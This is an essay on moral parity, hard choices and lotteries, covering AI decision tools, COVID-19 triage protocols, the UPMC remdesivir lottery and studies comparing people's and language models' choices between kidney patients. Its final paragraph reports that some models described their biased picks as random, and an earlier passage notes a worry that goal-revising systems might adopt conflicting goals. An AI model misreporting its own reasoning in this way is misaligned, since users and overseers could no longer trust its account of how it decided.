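Chang wants machines to recognise when options are on a par and bring people in to decide, and her Parity Model project at Oxford is trying to build this. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project that uses simplified "toy" models and has a British government-backed grant for AI safety. In the part on recruitment, the system alerts the hiring committee when two applicants are on a par. The committee members say which values matter most, and their answer shapes both the appointment and the algorithm's later behaviour. The team is also working on a prototype app that uses language models to help people recognise their own hard choices and commit to an option. A related project for military commanders is at an early stage. In *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang said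 that a fix was possible but would be expensive. Neither account gives any test results.

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that parity limits what AI can do. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to a single number. One number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, so the function cannot represent parity. Goodman also doubts that AI can learn people's values by observing their choices. If Marsh had radiotherapy, his choice wouldn't show whether he had thought it better all along or had committed himself to it on the spot.

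Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job applicants and has to be fair to men and women. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified, and the algorithm recommends exactly those people, qualified men and women have the same chance of being recommended, which satisfies one common definition of fairness. But men get more recommendations than women, which violates another. Goodman argues that some of these definitions are on a par, so people must commit to one of them, and that it would be "unconscionable" to delegate this commitment to AI. However, a conflict between two definitions does not show that they are on a par. One might be better for hiring, and Goodman does not apply the small-improvement test to them.

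Wang looks more closely at how software handles several goals at once. He calls options incommensurable whenever neither is better and they are not equal, whether or not Chang's theory of parity is right. One common method gives each goal a weight and adds up the results. Each of Marsh's treatments then gets a score, and because one score must be higher or the two must be equal, the method cannot represent the treatments as incommensurable. Another method keeps every option that cannot be improved in one respect without a loss in another. It would keep both treatments, but it would also keep both if the operation gave Marsh thirty years, which would make the choice easy. The method therefore cannot distinguish hard choices from easy ones or from exact ties.

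A language model can generate an explanation of why Marsh's choice is hard, but Wang regards this as a prediction of what a person making the decision would say. Asking the model a hundred times and getting evenly split answers would not show that the options are neither better nor equal, because equality or uncertainty can also produce an even split.

Wang thinks returning hard choices to people is often impractical. The software in a self-driving car continually chooses a path by weighing safety against comfort and progress. Handing every hard choice to the driver would defeat the software's purpose and create new dangers. Automated trading has a similar problem. Chang's remedy works better for choices that are rare and slow, such as Marsh's.

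Wang instead proposes detecting hard choices with an ensemble of scoring models that weight the goals slightly differently. The program recommends an option only if every model scores it highest. In Marsh's case, three models might value his voice at one year of life, a year and a half, and three years. The first two score the operation higher and the third scores radiotherapy higher, so the program reports a hard choice. An extra month of life from the operation changes none of these rankings. An extra eighteen months makes all three models score the operation higher, so the program recommends it. If every model gives two options the same score, as they should for Hill and Shaw, the program reports a tie.

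The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person in two minds to a jury in which each member has one permissible ranking. It also resembles Broome's account of vagueness, so a hospital could use an ensemble without deciding whether parity exists. But the result depends heavily on who sets the weights. If the designers allowed only values between 1 and 1.9 years, every model would favour the operation and nobody would tell Marsh that his choice was hard. Wang presents the ensemble as a concept and does not test whether it is technically feasible.

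Once a program has detected a hard choice, it can refer the choice to a person or pick at random. Wang also considers letting the program revise its goals until one option ranks highest, as people sometimes do when they deliberate. He knows of no technology that does this the way people do, and he worries that a system free to change its goals might adopt ones that conflict with ours.

Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that people could make the commitment in advance and build it into the machine. They agree with Chang that a robot has no will to put behind an option. If its designers program it always to prefer a voice to two extra years of life, it will no longer treat that choice as hard, but it may face a new hard choice between a voice and three extra years. It is also unclear what entitles designers to commit on other people's behalf. Someone who builds a faulty voting machine has power over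 an election but not the voters' right to decide it. A robot's owner may have the right to commit, but the robot would have to stop and contact the owner for instructions each time. Laitinen and Sahlgren end by asking whether a robot could instead treat both options as good enough and toss a coin, an idea they think deserves a closer look.

### When the options are two people's claims

Marsh was choosing for himself, but a hospital official may have to choose between two patients. Reed and Cole need the same surgeon this week, and the surgeon has time for only one of them. Treatment would give Reed about two more years of life and save Cole's voice. The official finds their claims on a par, since another month of life for Reed would not settle the matter. If she followed Chang's advice to Marsh, she would commit herself to one of the two values. If she committed to length of life, Reed would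 get the surgeon.

It is hard to see how she could justify this to Cole. His claim was no weaker than Reed's before she made her commitment, and nothing about either patient has changed since. Chang describes commitments as solo acts of the will. That suits Marsh, who has to live with the result, but here the result falls on Cole, who made no such commitment. In her complaint about AI, Chang herself told Cherwell that people who let well-meaning parents make all their choices sacrifice some of their agency. A similar concern applies to Cole, who had no say in which value should come first.

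A draw would at least treat the two men evenly. The usual argument for it, that equal claims deserve equal chances, does not apply directly because claims on a par are not equal. The hospital cannot easily work out the odds for a weighted lottery either. If Cole's voice is worth between one and three years of life, and the strength of a claim is proportional to these figures, Reed's chance should be somewhere between 2/5 and 2/3. Even odds fall within that range, and using them avoids imposing a ranking on the two men that nobody could defend. This is a weaker case for a coin than Hill and Shaw's, but Cole has even less reason to accept the official's commitment.

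Chang's objection to coin tosses does not necessarily rule out a toss between the two patients. She objects to tosses based only on how the options compare. Fairness to the patients is a further consideration, and it hardly arises in her usual examples of desserts and careers.

Committing herself after seeing both files also leaves the official open to favouritism. If she likes Reed she can commit to length of life, and if she likes Cole she can commit to speech, perhaps without noticing why. A coin prevents this, as Stone argued. Chang's recruitment system has the same weakness, because the committee sees the two applicants before it says which values matter most.

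A commitment is easier to defend when a hospital makes it publicly and in advance. Wang describes a study of rules for distributing donated livers in the United States. Sharing livers over a wider area gives the sickest patients better access, but longer journeys put the organs at greater risk. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of possible rules, identified those that were worse than another rule, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. The same rule applies to everybody, so somebody must decide what it will favour, and patients can argue about it before anyone knows who will lose. With such a rule, the hospital can also give Cole an explanation he can dispute, which it can't do with a coin toss.

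But a fixed rule makes the same kind of patient lose every time. If the hospital always puts length of life first and a hundred pairs like Reed and Cole arrive, all hundred patients who need the surgeon to save their voices will go without her, although none has a weaker claim. If the hospital tosses a coin for each pair, about fifty of those patients will get her. The hospital has to commit to some values when it writes its rules, but where those rules leave two patients' claims on a par, a draw is fairer to the loser than an official's commitment.

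## Ventilators and remdesivir in the COVID-19 pandemic: lotteries in medical triage

In March 2020, American hospitals expected to run short of ventilators. Normally every patient who needs a ventilator gets one, unless the patient or family refuses. In a shortage, some people whom a ventilator could have saved would die, so doctors and ethicists hurried to write rules for triage, the ranking of patients for scarce treatment. Most of these rules used chance only as a late step or not at all. But within a few months, a hospital group in Pennsylvania was using a lottery from the start to decide who would get the drug remdesivir.

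### How the protocols ranked patients

In *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, a widely cited article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues put saving lives first. They treated extra years of life as a secondary aim, relevant only between patients with similar chances of survival. Among patients with similar prognoses, even if not exactly tied, they recommended random selection, such as a lottery. They preferred this to making finer predictions about these patients because doctors in a pandemic have little time and limited information.

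*A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds* (White and Lo, 2020) described a points system that many American hospitals were adopting. The April 2020 version of the University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* gives the details. Each patient has a SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 24. A score below 6 earns one point, 6 to 8 two, 9 to 11 three, and 12 or more four. The triage officer adds two points if the patient has less than five years to live even if treatment succeeds, or four if he will probably die within one year. Totals run from 1 to 8, and patients with the lowest totals get priority.

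If patients tie, the younger age group goes first (12 to 40, 41 to 60, 61 to 75, then over 75). The policy also recommends priority for people who are vital to the acute care response, possibly as another tie-breaker. Only patients who are still tied after this enter a lottery.

*Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found 26 states with public guidelines, and its table shows a lottery as an initial tie-breaker in only four. New York used a lottery alone; Kansas and Maryland allowed either a lottery or first come, first served; and Michigan allowed those two or age. Ten states named no tie-breaker. The table covers only initial tie-breakers, so it leaves out lotteries used as the last tie-breaker, as in Pittsburgh.

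### Ties that come from the scoring

Under the April 2020 policy, patients with SOFA scores of 6 and 8 both get two points, so they tie. A patient with a score of 9 gets three points and has lower priority than both. The policy's writers chose that cutoff, and nothing in the patients' condition makes 6 equal to 8 but 8 different from 9. Other protocols use different cutoffs. According to *Winning the Lottery* (2025), which compares six protocols, New York treats a SOFA score above 11 as a poor prognosis, while a Maryland protocol does so only for a score above 14. A patient who scores 13 would count as having a poor prognosis in New York but not under the Maryland protocol.

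Jølstad and Gustavsson (2023), in *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting*, point out that the number of ties depends on how small a difference a system treats as morally relevant. A hospital that counted healthy years of life precisely would hardly ever find a tie. Australian pandemic guidelines sorted patients into only two groups, high and low priority, so ties would be common.

The Pittsburgh policy lets each hospital rank patients by their full score or group them by colour, with red for scores of 1 to 3, orange for 4 and 5, and yellow for 6 to 8. This choice can change who gets the ventilator. Suppose a 40-year-old scores 3 and a 41-year-old scores 1. Under full scores, the 41-year-old goes first because his prospects are better. Under colours, both patients are red, and the 40-year-old goes first because he belongs to the younger age group. Their raw scores would matter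 only if they were in the same age group.

The University of Pittsburgh considers both methods reasonable. The full scale uses all the information and avoids arbitrary cut-off points. Broad groups stop marginal differences on a little-tested scale from deciding who gets a ventilator. There is good evidence that the scales are rough. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied New York's guideline and White and Lo's original one to the records of 40,439 intensive care admissions. New York's put 9 per cent in the lowest priority group and White and Lo's put 4 per cent there, but only 1.6 per cent were in the lowest group under both. All these patients had received ventilators. Of those in New York's lowest group, 39 per cent left hospital alive, as did 56 per cent of those in White and Lo's. Their prospects may still have been worse than other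 patients', but the two guidelines disagree too much to support fine distinctions between patients.

### An AI that predicts 61 and 63 per cent

In April 2021 the University of Pittsburgh (2021) replaced the SOFA bands with bands for the predicted risk of dying in hospital: below 25 per cent, 25 to 49, 50 to 75, and above 75. An AI system could supply that prediction. Suppose it predicts that Nash would have a 39 per cent risk of dying if given the last ventilator and Boyd a 37 per cent risk, and that its predictions are typically off by five points. Both men fall in the 25 to 49 band. If they also tie on the policy's other criteria and are of similar age, the hospital draws lots. A hospital that ranked patients by the raw prediction would give the ventilator to Boyd.

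The prediction is weak evidence that Boyd's chances are better. If each prediction has a standard error of five points and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(5² + 5²), or about seven points, which is more than three times the gap. If the errors also follow a bell curve and we know nothing else about the men, the chance that Boyd has the better prospects is about three in five.

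A hospital that cared only about saving lives might still choose Boyd, since three in five is better than even. If the predictions are right on average, choosing the patient with a 63 per cent chance of survival saves 63 lives in 100 such cases, whereas tossing a coin saves 62. Choosing Boyd for this small gain reduces Nash's chance of getting the ventilator from a half to zero. Emanuel and colleagues would presumably draw lots. One of their two reasons is weaker here because the AI takes no time, but the other, limited information, still applies.

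The five-point figure also doesn't show whether the AI makes the same error for every patient. If it is five points too pessimistic about everybody, the error doesn't affect Boyd's lead. But patients like Nash will repeatedly lose close decisions if the AI is too pessimistic only about them, because the error is then a bias rather than random noise. The hospital therefore needs to know how accurately the AI predicts the gap between two patients, and whether that accuracy holds for different groups.

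Grouping risks into bands does not remove the problem either. If the AI had estimated the risks of death at 26 and 24 per cent, the same two-point gap would have decided between the patients, because 25 per cent is a boundary between bands. A patient whose true risk is 26 per cent would have about a 42 per cent chance of being wrongly placed below that boundary.

The hospital could instead draw lots whenever two predictions are within, say, six points of each other. This works for Nash and Boyd but can fail with three patients. If their predicted chances are 61, 66 and 71 per cent, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the third ranks above the first. A draw between the second and third would exclude the first, although he is tied with the second. A lottery weighted by predicted survival needs no cutoff and would give Nash a 49 per cent chance against Boyd.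 But when patients' prospects differ greatly, it would lead to more deaths, and Piller's objection to lopsided weighted lotteries would apply. A sensible rule would rank patients when the gap between their predictions is clearly larger than the error and draw lots otherwise, though some borderline cases would remain awkward.

Researchers can use simulations to estimate how many lives would be lost overall under a lottery. For *Simulating crisis triage*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the records of 2,365 patients on ventilators in a New York City hospital system in spring 2020. They ran eight strategies 10,000 times each, including a plain lottery and first come, first served, and assumed in the main analysis that anyone who lost a ventilator would die. Their May 2026 paper describes the method, and the survival results are left for a later one. When part of a patient's SOFA score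 was missing, the researchers counted it as normal, which they say is also what happens in practice. A patient whose liver was never tested could therefore look healthier than he was, and an AI that learned from such records could make the same mistake.

### The remdesivir lottery

American regulators authorised the antiviral drug remdesivir for emergency use in patients with severe COVID-19. Patients qualified if they needed extra oxygen, a ventilator or an artificial lung, or if their blood oxygen was 94 per cent or lower on ordinary air. There was not enough for all of them. The Pennsylvania Department of Health, in its *Ethical Allocation Framework for Emerging Treatments of COVID-19*, advised hospitals against both first come, first served and a completely random lottery, because neither would reduce health disparities or do the most good for the community. It described a weighted lottery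 as one acceptable method. This lottery also appears in the University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020).

The hospital first works out a baseline chance by dividing the number of available courses of the drug by the number of eligible patients it expects before the next delivery. It then adjusts the baseline for each patient:

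| Patient | Weight | Chance if the baseline is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| No special factor | 1 | 25% |
| Lives in a disadvantaged neighbourhood | 1.25 | 31% |
| Essential worker | 1.25 | 31% |
| Both of these | 1.5 | 38% |
| Likely to die within a year of another illness | 0.5 | 13% |
| Likely to die within a year, with one of the two increases | 0.75 | 19% |

A neighbourhood counts as disadvantaged if it scores at least 8 out of 10 on the Area Deprivation Index. Essential workers include bus drivers, cleaners and grocery clerks as well as nurses.

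White, McCreary and colleagues (2022), in *A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics*, describe how the hospital group UPMC put the policy into practice. UPMC shared a supply meant for one large Pittsburgh hospital among all 21 of its hospitals in western Pennsylvania. Each day the allocation team received an automatic list of newly admitted patients who had tested positive. A team member phoned each patient's doctor to check eligibility and ask about the weighting factors. Staff in Pittsburgh who did not know the patients' demographic details then ran one draw for all the hospitals. When evidence emerged that remdesivir helped less once a patient was on a ventilator or an artificial lung, the team halved those patients' chances too. McCreary (2024), in *Design and Implementation of a Weighted Lottery*, adds that from June 2020 pregnancy increased a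 patient's odds.

One example in the paper is a nurse's aide who lives in a very disadvantaged neighbourhood. There are five courses of the drug for ten expected patients, so the baseline chance is 50 per cent. The aide's job and address each raise that by a quarter, so his chance is 0.5 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 75 per cent. The team generates a random number from 1 to 100, and he gets the drug if it is 75 or lower. The number is 11, so he gets it. If he also had a cancer likely to kill him within a year, his chance would be 0.5 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.5), or 50 per cent.

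The policy guards against repeated draws by entering each patient only once and requiring two people to witness and record each number. Patients can appeal if the team got a fact about them wrong, such as their address, but not because they object to the lottery itself.

In this lottery, each patient has his own number to beat and is not compared with other patients, as Hill and Shaw would be in a toss. The number of winners therefore varies. If four patients arrive on the same day with a 25 per cent chance each, there is a 42 per cent chance that exactly one wins, a 32 per cent chance that nobody wins and a 26 per cent chance that two or more win. The method suits a drug that has to last for weeks, because some of the people competing for it have not yet reached the hospital.

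White told The New York Times, in *Who Gets the Covid-19 Vaccine First?*, that the lottery began in early June with 64 patients and enough drug for one in four. The supply seems to have improved, because White and colleagues report 55 courses for 93 eligible patients over 24 days of shortage. The team followed the lottery protocol every day it was needed and allocated all 55 courses. It had set the baseline slightly high to avoid wasting any drug, and the supply ran out for the last three days.

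Essential workers had an average chance of 60 per cent of getting the drug, compared with 47 per cent in an unweighted lottery. For patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods the figures were 57 and 48 per cent, and for those close to death from another illness they were 26 and 42 per cent. These differences mostly confirm that the team applied its own weights. With so few patients, the researchers could not show a statistically significant effect on who actually got the drug.

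Black and white patients won the lottery at similar rates, 61 and 59 per cent. The weights should have favoured Black patients somewhat, since 68 per cent of them lived in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, compared with 33 per cent of white patients. Applying the weights to the shares in the paper gives Black patients an average chance of winning about a tenth higher, or roughly six percentage points. But there were only about 28 Black patients, so luck could easily have hidden an advantage of that size. White and colleagues accept that equal access may not be enough to narrow the gap in deaths.

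The weights also combine different kinds of reason. The University of Pittsburgh favours essential workers partly because society needs them and partly because society owes them for the risks they take. Only the second reason gives a worker a claim in Broome's sense. Dying patients get a lower chance because the drug could benefit others more. So the odds reflect more than the strength of each patient's claim. Nobody derived the figure of 25 per cent from a theory of fairness. Its authority comes from the process by which ethicists, economists and clinicians designed the lottery and a committee of patients and families endorsed it.

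UPMC used the method again from December 2021 for Evusheld, an antibody treatment for people with weak immune systems. According to McCreary, UPMC had 450 doses for more than 200,000 patients. The team limited the lottery to the 10,834 patients at highest risk and doubled the odds for those from disadvantaged areas. It left out the other weights because it had found them impractical on that scale.

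### First come, first served

Five of the 26 state guidelines allowed first come, first served as an initial tie-breaker. The rule is simple, and it can look like a natural lottery because people do not choose when to fall ill. Emanuel and colleagues object that it favours people who live near a hospital and penalises those who fall ill later because they followed public health advice. It would also encourage crowds if used for drugs and vaccines. They accept it for kidneys, where the shortage is permanent and patients can survive while they wait.

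The remdesivir lottery removed some of these advantages. Because patients were listed automatically, they did not need a doctor who knew about the drug and asked for it. But the draw included only inpatients, so it could not help people who did not reach a hospital.

The lottery also created a new grievance. Because the team was saving courses of the drug for later patients, someone could lose the draw while the pharmacy still had some. His family might reasonably ask why he should go without it for the sake of someone not yet in hospital. The best answer is that next week's patients will have equally strong claims, and arriving first does not strengthen his. That answer depends on a good forecast, because if the expected patients never come, he has lost his chance for nothing. The team therefore reviewed the odds every week.

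### Priority to the young

White and Lo defend age as a tie-breaker by arguing that younger patients are worse off because they have had less opportunity to live through the stages of life. The University of Pittsburgh adds that giving younger patients priority would partly offset racial inequality, because minority patients were dying of COVID-19 at younger ages.

Jølstad and Gustavsson ask why age, if it matters, should matter only in a tie. A hospital that thinks age deserves a little weight can give it that weight in the main score. If the hospital makes age a tie-breaker instead, age decides every tie but has no effect on other comparisons. And if age is too unimportant to affect the main score, it is hard to see how it can outweigh the case for giving tied patients an equal chance. One reply is that keeping a contentious factor out of the main score limits the damage if the hospital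 has misjudged its importance. But this offers little protection where broad score bands make ties common, as in the case of the 40-year-old who is chosen over a 41-year-old with a better score.

The 2021 revision avoids that result by using age only when the difference is "significant", and gives 45 and 85 as an example. It sets no threshold, so a triage officer has to decide whether the gap between 45 and 60 counts. Pittsburgh's own remdesivir policy instead hid patients' ages from the allocation team.

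### Who draws the lots

Lotteries are rare in medicine. *Lottery or Triage?* (2025) mentions Oregon's draw for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, as one of the few examples. Jølstad and Gustavsson, who favour lotteries, worry that having to flip a coin for a patient's life would distress health workers and that the public might object. They present these as practical concerns for further research and give no survey evidence for them.

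Under both Pittsburgh policies, a separate team ranks the patients or runs the draw instead of the bedside doctor. This is meant to reduce bias and spare the doctor moral distress. It also resolves a conflict of duties, because a doctor should do her best for her own patient and cannot easily judge impartially between him and a stranger. She still has to give the team accurate information and may have to tell the family the result.

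McCreary's slides include suggested answers for those conversations. If relatives accuse staff of playing God, staff can reply that all hospitals are following the same state rules and that a lottery is the fairest way to treat everyone alike. The claim about state rules is overstated, because the Pennsylvania Department of Health had left hospitals to write their own policies and called the weighted lottery only one possible method. If a patient loses the draw, staff should tell the family that the hospital group chose to use a lottery.

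The team ran every draw, which shows that hospital staff can carry out a lottery under pressure. But the lottery was for a drug still under investigation, and patients who lost continued to receive all their other treatment. So this is much weaker evidence that staff would be willing to draw lots for a ventilator, when the patient who loses will probably die.

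## One kidney and two patients: what people and language models do when they may toss a coin

Researchers have studied how people would make life-and-death choices by asking them about imaginary cases. In the usual case, there is one kidney for two patients, and the one who doesn't get it is likely to die within a year. Researchers have since given such cases to language models too, and have let both people and models leave the choice to chance. People do this about 30% of the time. Language models almost never did in one study, but did more than 80% of the time in another.

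### Equally large sets of matches

Programs that allocate real kidneys already run into ties. A kidney exchange helps patients whose donors are willing but incompatible. Suppose Adams has blood type A and his willing donor, his wife, has type B. Baker has type B and a donor with type A, so the two men can swap donors and both get a transplant. Brown is in the same position as Baker. Adams's wife can give only one kidney, so either Baker or Brown must go without. Either swap produces two transplants, so counting transplants gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

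*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) starts from an example like this. A large exchange has many possible swaps, as well as longer cycles in which each donor gives to the next patient in the cycle. The program looks for the combination that yields the most transplants without including anyone twice. When several combinations tie for the most transplants, the result depends on details of the software rather than on a lottery, so Brown might lose every time the program runs on the same data.

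Freedman and colleagues wanted people's moral judgements to break these ties. They first asked 100 people which features of a patient should affect priority for a kidney and which should not. People most often said that age should, followed by health habits such as drinking and then general health. The researchers then described eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs and had to choose one patient from each.

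The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method, turned these choices into a score for each kind of patient. If two patients have scores p and q, the model predicts that a share p/(p + q) of people will choose the first. The 30-year-old light drinker without cancer scored 1, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer scored 0.003. Suppose Baker is 30 and drinks heavily, Brown is 70 and hardly drinks, and neither has had cancer. Their scores are 0.103 and 0.070, so the model predicts that about 60 per cent of people would choose Baker.

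The new program's first run finds the largest possible number of transplants. From the combinations that reach this number, its second run selects the one whose patients have the highest total score. The scores can therefore never reduce the number of transplants. Freedman and colleagues limited them to this role because their survey had not asked whether two preferred patients should come before three others.

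Baker now gets the kidney every time, although about 40 per cent of people would have given it to Brown. The formula p/(p + q) has the same form as Broome's weighted lottery, so the exchange could have used the scores to give Brown a 40 per cent chance. That would still require an argument that a patient's popularity in a survey measures the strength of his claim. When the scores are used only to break ties, almost all that matters is their order. When the researchers replaced them with nearly equal ones, from 1 for the most popular kind of patient down to 0.993 for the least popular, the results hardly changed. Broome's complaint about giving the good to whoever has the slightly stronger claim applies here too, because a tiny difference in score can decide who gets the kidney.

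The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times with each program to see who would gain and lose. Both programs matched about 61.7 per cent of pairs overall, so the scores mostly moved transplants from some patients to others. The old program matched each kind of patient at about the same rate, much as random tie-breaking would. The new one matched the most popular kind nearly twice as often as the least popular.

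Almost all of this effect fell on the pairs that are hardest to match. These include patients with type O blood, who can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and pairs whose donor has type AB blood and can give only to an AB patient. An elderly heavy drinker with type O blood would lose much of his chance of a match, while one in an easily matched pair would barely be affected. Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and do not recommend these scores for a real exchange. They would want patients, donors and surgeons to help set the priorities, and they would want features such as age to have more than two possible values.

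### What people mean by a coin toss

Nobody in that survey could say that Baker and Brown should have equal chances, so a 60–40 split might come from people with firm but opposite views, or from people who hardly cared which patient they named. The surveys behind *Indecision Modeling* gave some participants a third option, to toss a coin. In the paper's main example, two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants who had to choose a patient overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most of those who could toss a coin chose to do so.

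In the first survey, 60 people had to choose between the patients in each of 15 pairs, while another 62 could also toss a coin. Those 62 tossed in 275 of their 930 answers, or about 30 per cent. A majority tossed on only one question. On that question, 54 of the 60 people who could not toss chose the same patient. Of the 62 who could, 35 tossed, 22 chose that patient and five chose the other.

The researchers rejected both counting a toss as half a vote for each patient and ignoring it. If a toss simply meant that the person had no preference, people who would have tossed should split evenly when they have to choose. The group without a coin gave 83 per cent of its votes to the more popular patient in each pair. In the group with a coin, that share was 77 per cent when tosses counted as half votes and 89 per cent when they were ignored.

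If the two groups were otherwise alike, the figures imply that people who would have tossed a coin chose the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time when they had no coin. The same calculation gives about 97 per cent for the question with 35 tosses, but that estimate is based on very few people. Many of the people who would have tossed therefore probably saw that a difference favoured one patient, but preferred not to let it decide who got the kidney.

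The second survey tried to find out when people toss. Each of 132 participants saw 40 pairs of patients with randomly chosen ages, drinking habits and numbers of dependent children. The researchers set aside 26 people who never tossed, and fitted several models to the answers of each of the other 106. Every model of indecision gives each patient a score based on the three features, but the models disagree about what makes people toss:

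| The person tosses when | Best model for |
|---|---|
| The patients' scores are close | 29 people |
| Both patients have high scores | 22 people |
| The patients' scores are far apart | 11 people |
| Both patients have low scores | 8 people |
| Neither patient is better in every respect | Nobody |

A neural network, which does not explain the tosses, did best for 30 people, and two simpler models did best for the other six.

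The cause is not a strict rule in any of the models. In the model based on close scores, the probability of a toss is e^λ divided by (e^λ + e^d + e^−d), where d is the gap between the two patients' scores and λ is the person's general readiness to toss. Someone with λ = 1 tosses most often in a tie, about 58 per cent of the time, but still tosses about 27 per cent of the time when one patient is clearly ahead, with a gap of 2.

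Near-equality best explained the tosses of just over a quarter of these people. Others may toss because both patients seem so deserving that they cannot bear to turn either away. It is harder to understand why anyone would toss because the scores are far apart, and the researchers were surprised that this model did so well. Each model was trained on only 20 of a person's answers, so its success with any one person may be partly luck. The model in which people toss because each patient has some advantage over the other is the closest to Chang's hard choices, and it was nobody's best fit. But it is a crude version of her idea, since options can have competing advantages without being on a par.

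These results also count against basing priorities on forced choices. *Indecision Modeling* warns that such surveys may be biased against people who drink more than average. An exchange that used Freedman's method with finer categories of drinking could give a kidney to one man rather than another because he had one drink fewer a week. An overwhelming majority of respondents would choose the lighter drinker, and the program would follow them, although most of them might have preferred a coin toss.

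### Models that rarely tossed

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 14 of these pairs to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The patients differed in one feature in nine of the pairs, and in two or three features in the other five. Each model went through the series 60 times, with its earlier answers still in the conversation.

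When the only options were the two patients, people chose the less popular one in 17 per cent of their answers. For the eight models with published figures, the share ranged from 0.2 to 6 per cent. When the researchers added the option "Flip a coin", the models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still much less often than people did.

The researchers also replaced the coin toss with each of four other options: both patients deserved the kidney, neither did, they were too similar, or the model needed more information. Most models still named a patient nearly every time. Removing the earlier answers from the conversation had a small effect. Gemini 1.5 Pro then always tossed the coin on two of the pairs in which only drinking differed, and two other models always did so on one such pair.

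None of the 14 pairs contains two identical patients, so a model that never tosses a coin has not necessarily overlooked a tie. In one of the closest pairs, both patients are 32 and have no children, but one doesn't drink and the other has one drink a day. When it couldn't toss a coin, GPT-4o chose the non-drinker all 60 times. It may treat one drink a day as a reason to prefer the non-drinker, as most people do when they have to choose.

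Pairs that differed only in the number of dependents provide better evidence that the models missed ties. When the researchers described the second patient first, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in five of the 14 pairs, and GPT-4o did so in one. All of these reversals came in pairs that differed in dependents. If the order of the descriptions can reverse a model's choice, the difference between the patients can hardly be what decides it, so a coin toss would have been more appropriate.

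Dickerson and colleagues also tried to teach four smaller models when to toss a coin. They trained them on 30 answers from each of 132 people, 3,960 in all, and tested them on ten further answers from each person. None of the four tossed the coin before training, but all did afterwards. With the coin as an option, the best model, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 45 per cent of people's answers before training and 66 per cent afterwards.

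The models learned to toss a coin, but not when a person would toss one. More than 60 per cent of their tosses were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had tossed. If people tossed in 30 per cent of cases, as in the first survey, a model that tossed at random would be wrong in 70 per cent of its tosses. The trained models may therefore have been only slightly better than chance.

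The test was hard, however, because the models were given descriptions of the two patients but no information about whose answer they were predicting, and people disagree about when to toss a coin. A simple neural network trained on the same answers was right about 67 per cent of the time, almost the same as Qwen. When the researchers fitted a separate small network to some of each person's answers, it correctly predicted 76 per cent of the rest. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from using one model to predict many people. Besides, a system that copied people perfectly would also copy their coin tosses between patients who are not tied.

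### Models that usually ask for a draw

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found almost the opposite with a different pair of patients. Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs, any of which can damage the kidneys, but stopped after the diagnosis. Patient A had no such history. B's doctor thought a relapse unlikely and expected him to do as well as A after a transplant. The model could choose A, choose B or decide randomly.

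The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran seven with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, which made 19 configurations. The human answers came from *Should responsibility affect who gets a kidney?* (Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2024). People gave the kidney to A in 67.6 per cent of cases and to B in 3.2 per cent, which leaves about 29 per cent for a random decision. Models with reasoning on gave it to A in only 9.4 per cent of cases, and those without it did so in 24.7 per cent. Across all 19 configurations, the models chose to decide randomly in about 83 per cent of cases.

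In a related set of cases, both people and models rated patients as responsible for their own harmful habits, with averages of 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. But models rated it as more unfair than people did to decide on the basis of B's habit. Their average agreement that it would be unfair was 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people. People's average was close to the neutral midpoint of 4, even though most of them had just used B's habit to decide.

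The models' choices also depended on what B could have known. If B had known the risks, the models gave A the kidney in 24.2 per cent of cases. If B hadn't known and had no easy way to find out, the share fell to 7.5 per cent. People's ratings barely changed between these versions. B's responsibility therefore had some effect on the models' choices, but far less than on people's.

Because the earlier study had found so few coin tosses, Hosseini and colleagues asked five of the models the question again with different wordings. The models chose the third option in 79 per cent of cases when it was worded "decide randomly", 78 per cent when it was "leave it to chance" and 74 per cent when it was "flip a coin". The wording therefore explains little of the gap between the studies.

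When the option was "decline to choose", the figure was still 59 per cent. The researchers emphasise the fall, which suggests that the models chose the coin partly because it gives both patients equal chances. But declining gives neither patient a chance of the kidney unless somebody else then decides. The models still chose it often, which suggests that part of their apparent support for a lottery is a tendency to avoid naming a patient. People toss coins for a similar reason, according to *Indecision Modeling*.

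The models' written reasoning somewhat supports the fairness explanation. The researchers collected 450 answers with reasons from five configurations. In 279 of them, the model had rated B as highly responsible and still decided randomly. In 97 per cent of those, the text both acknowledged B's responsibility and appealed to fairness or equal treatment. The researchers sorted the texts mainly by keywords, a method they call coarse. A model's stated reasons can also be misleading, since some models described their biased picks as random.

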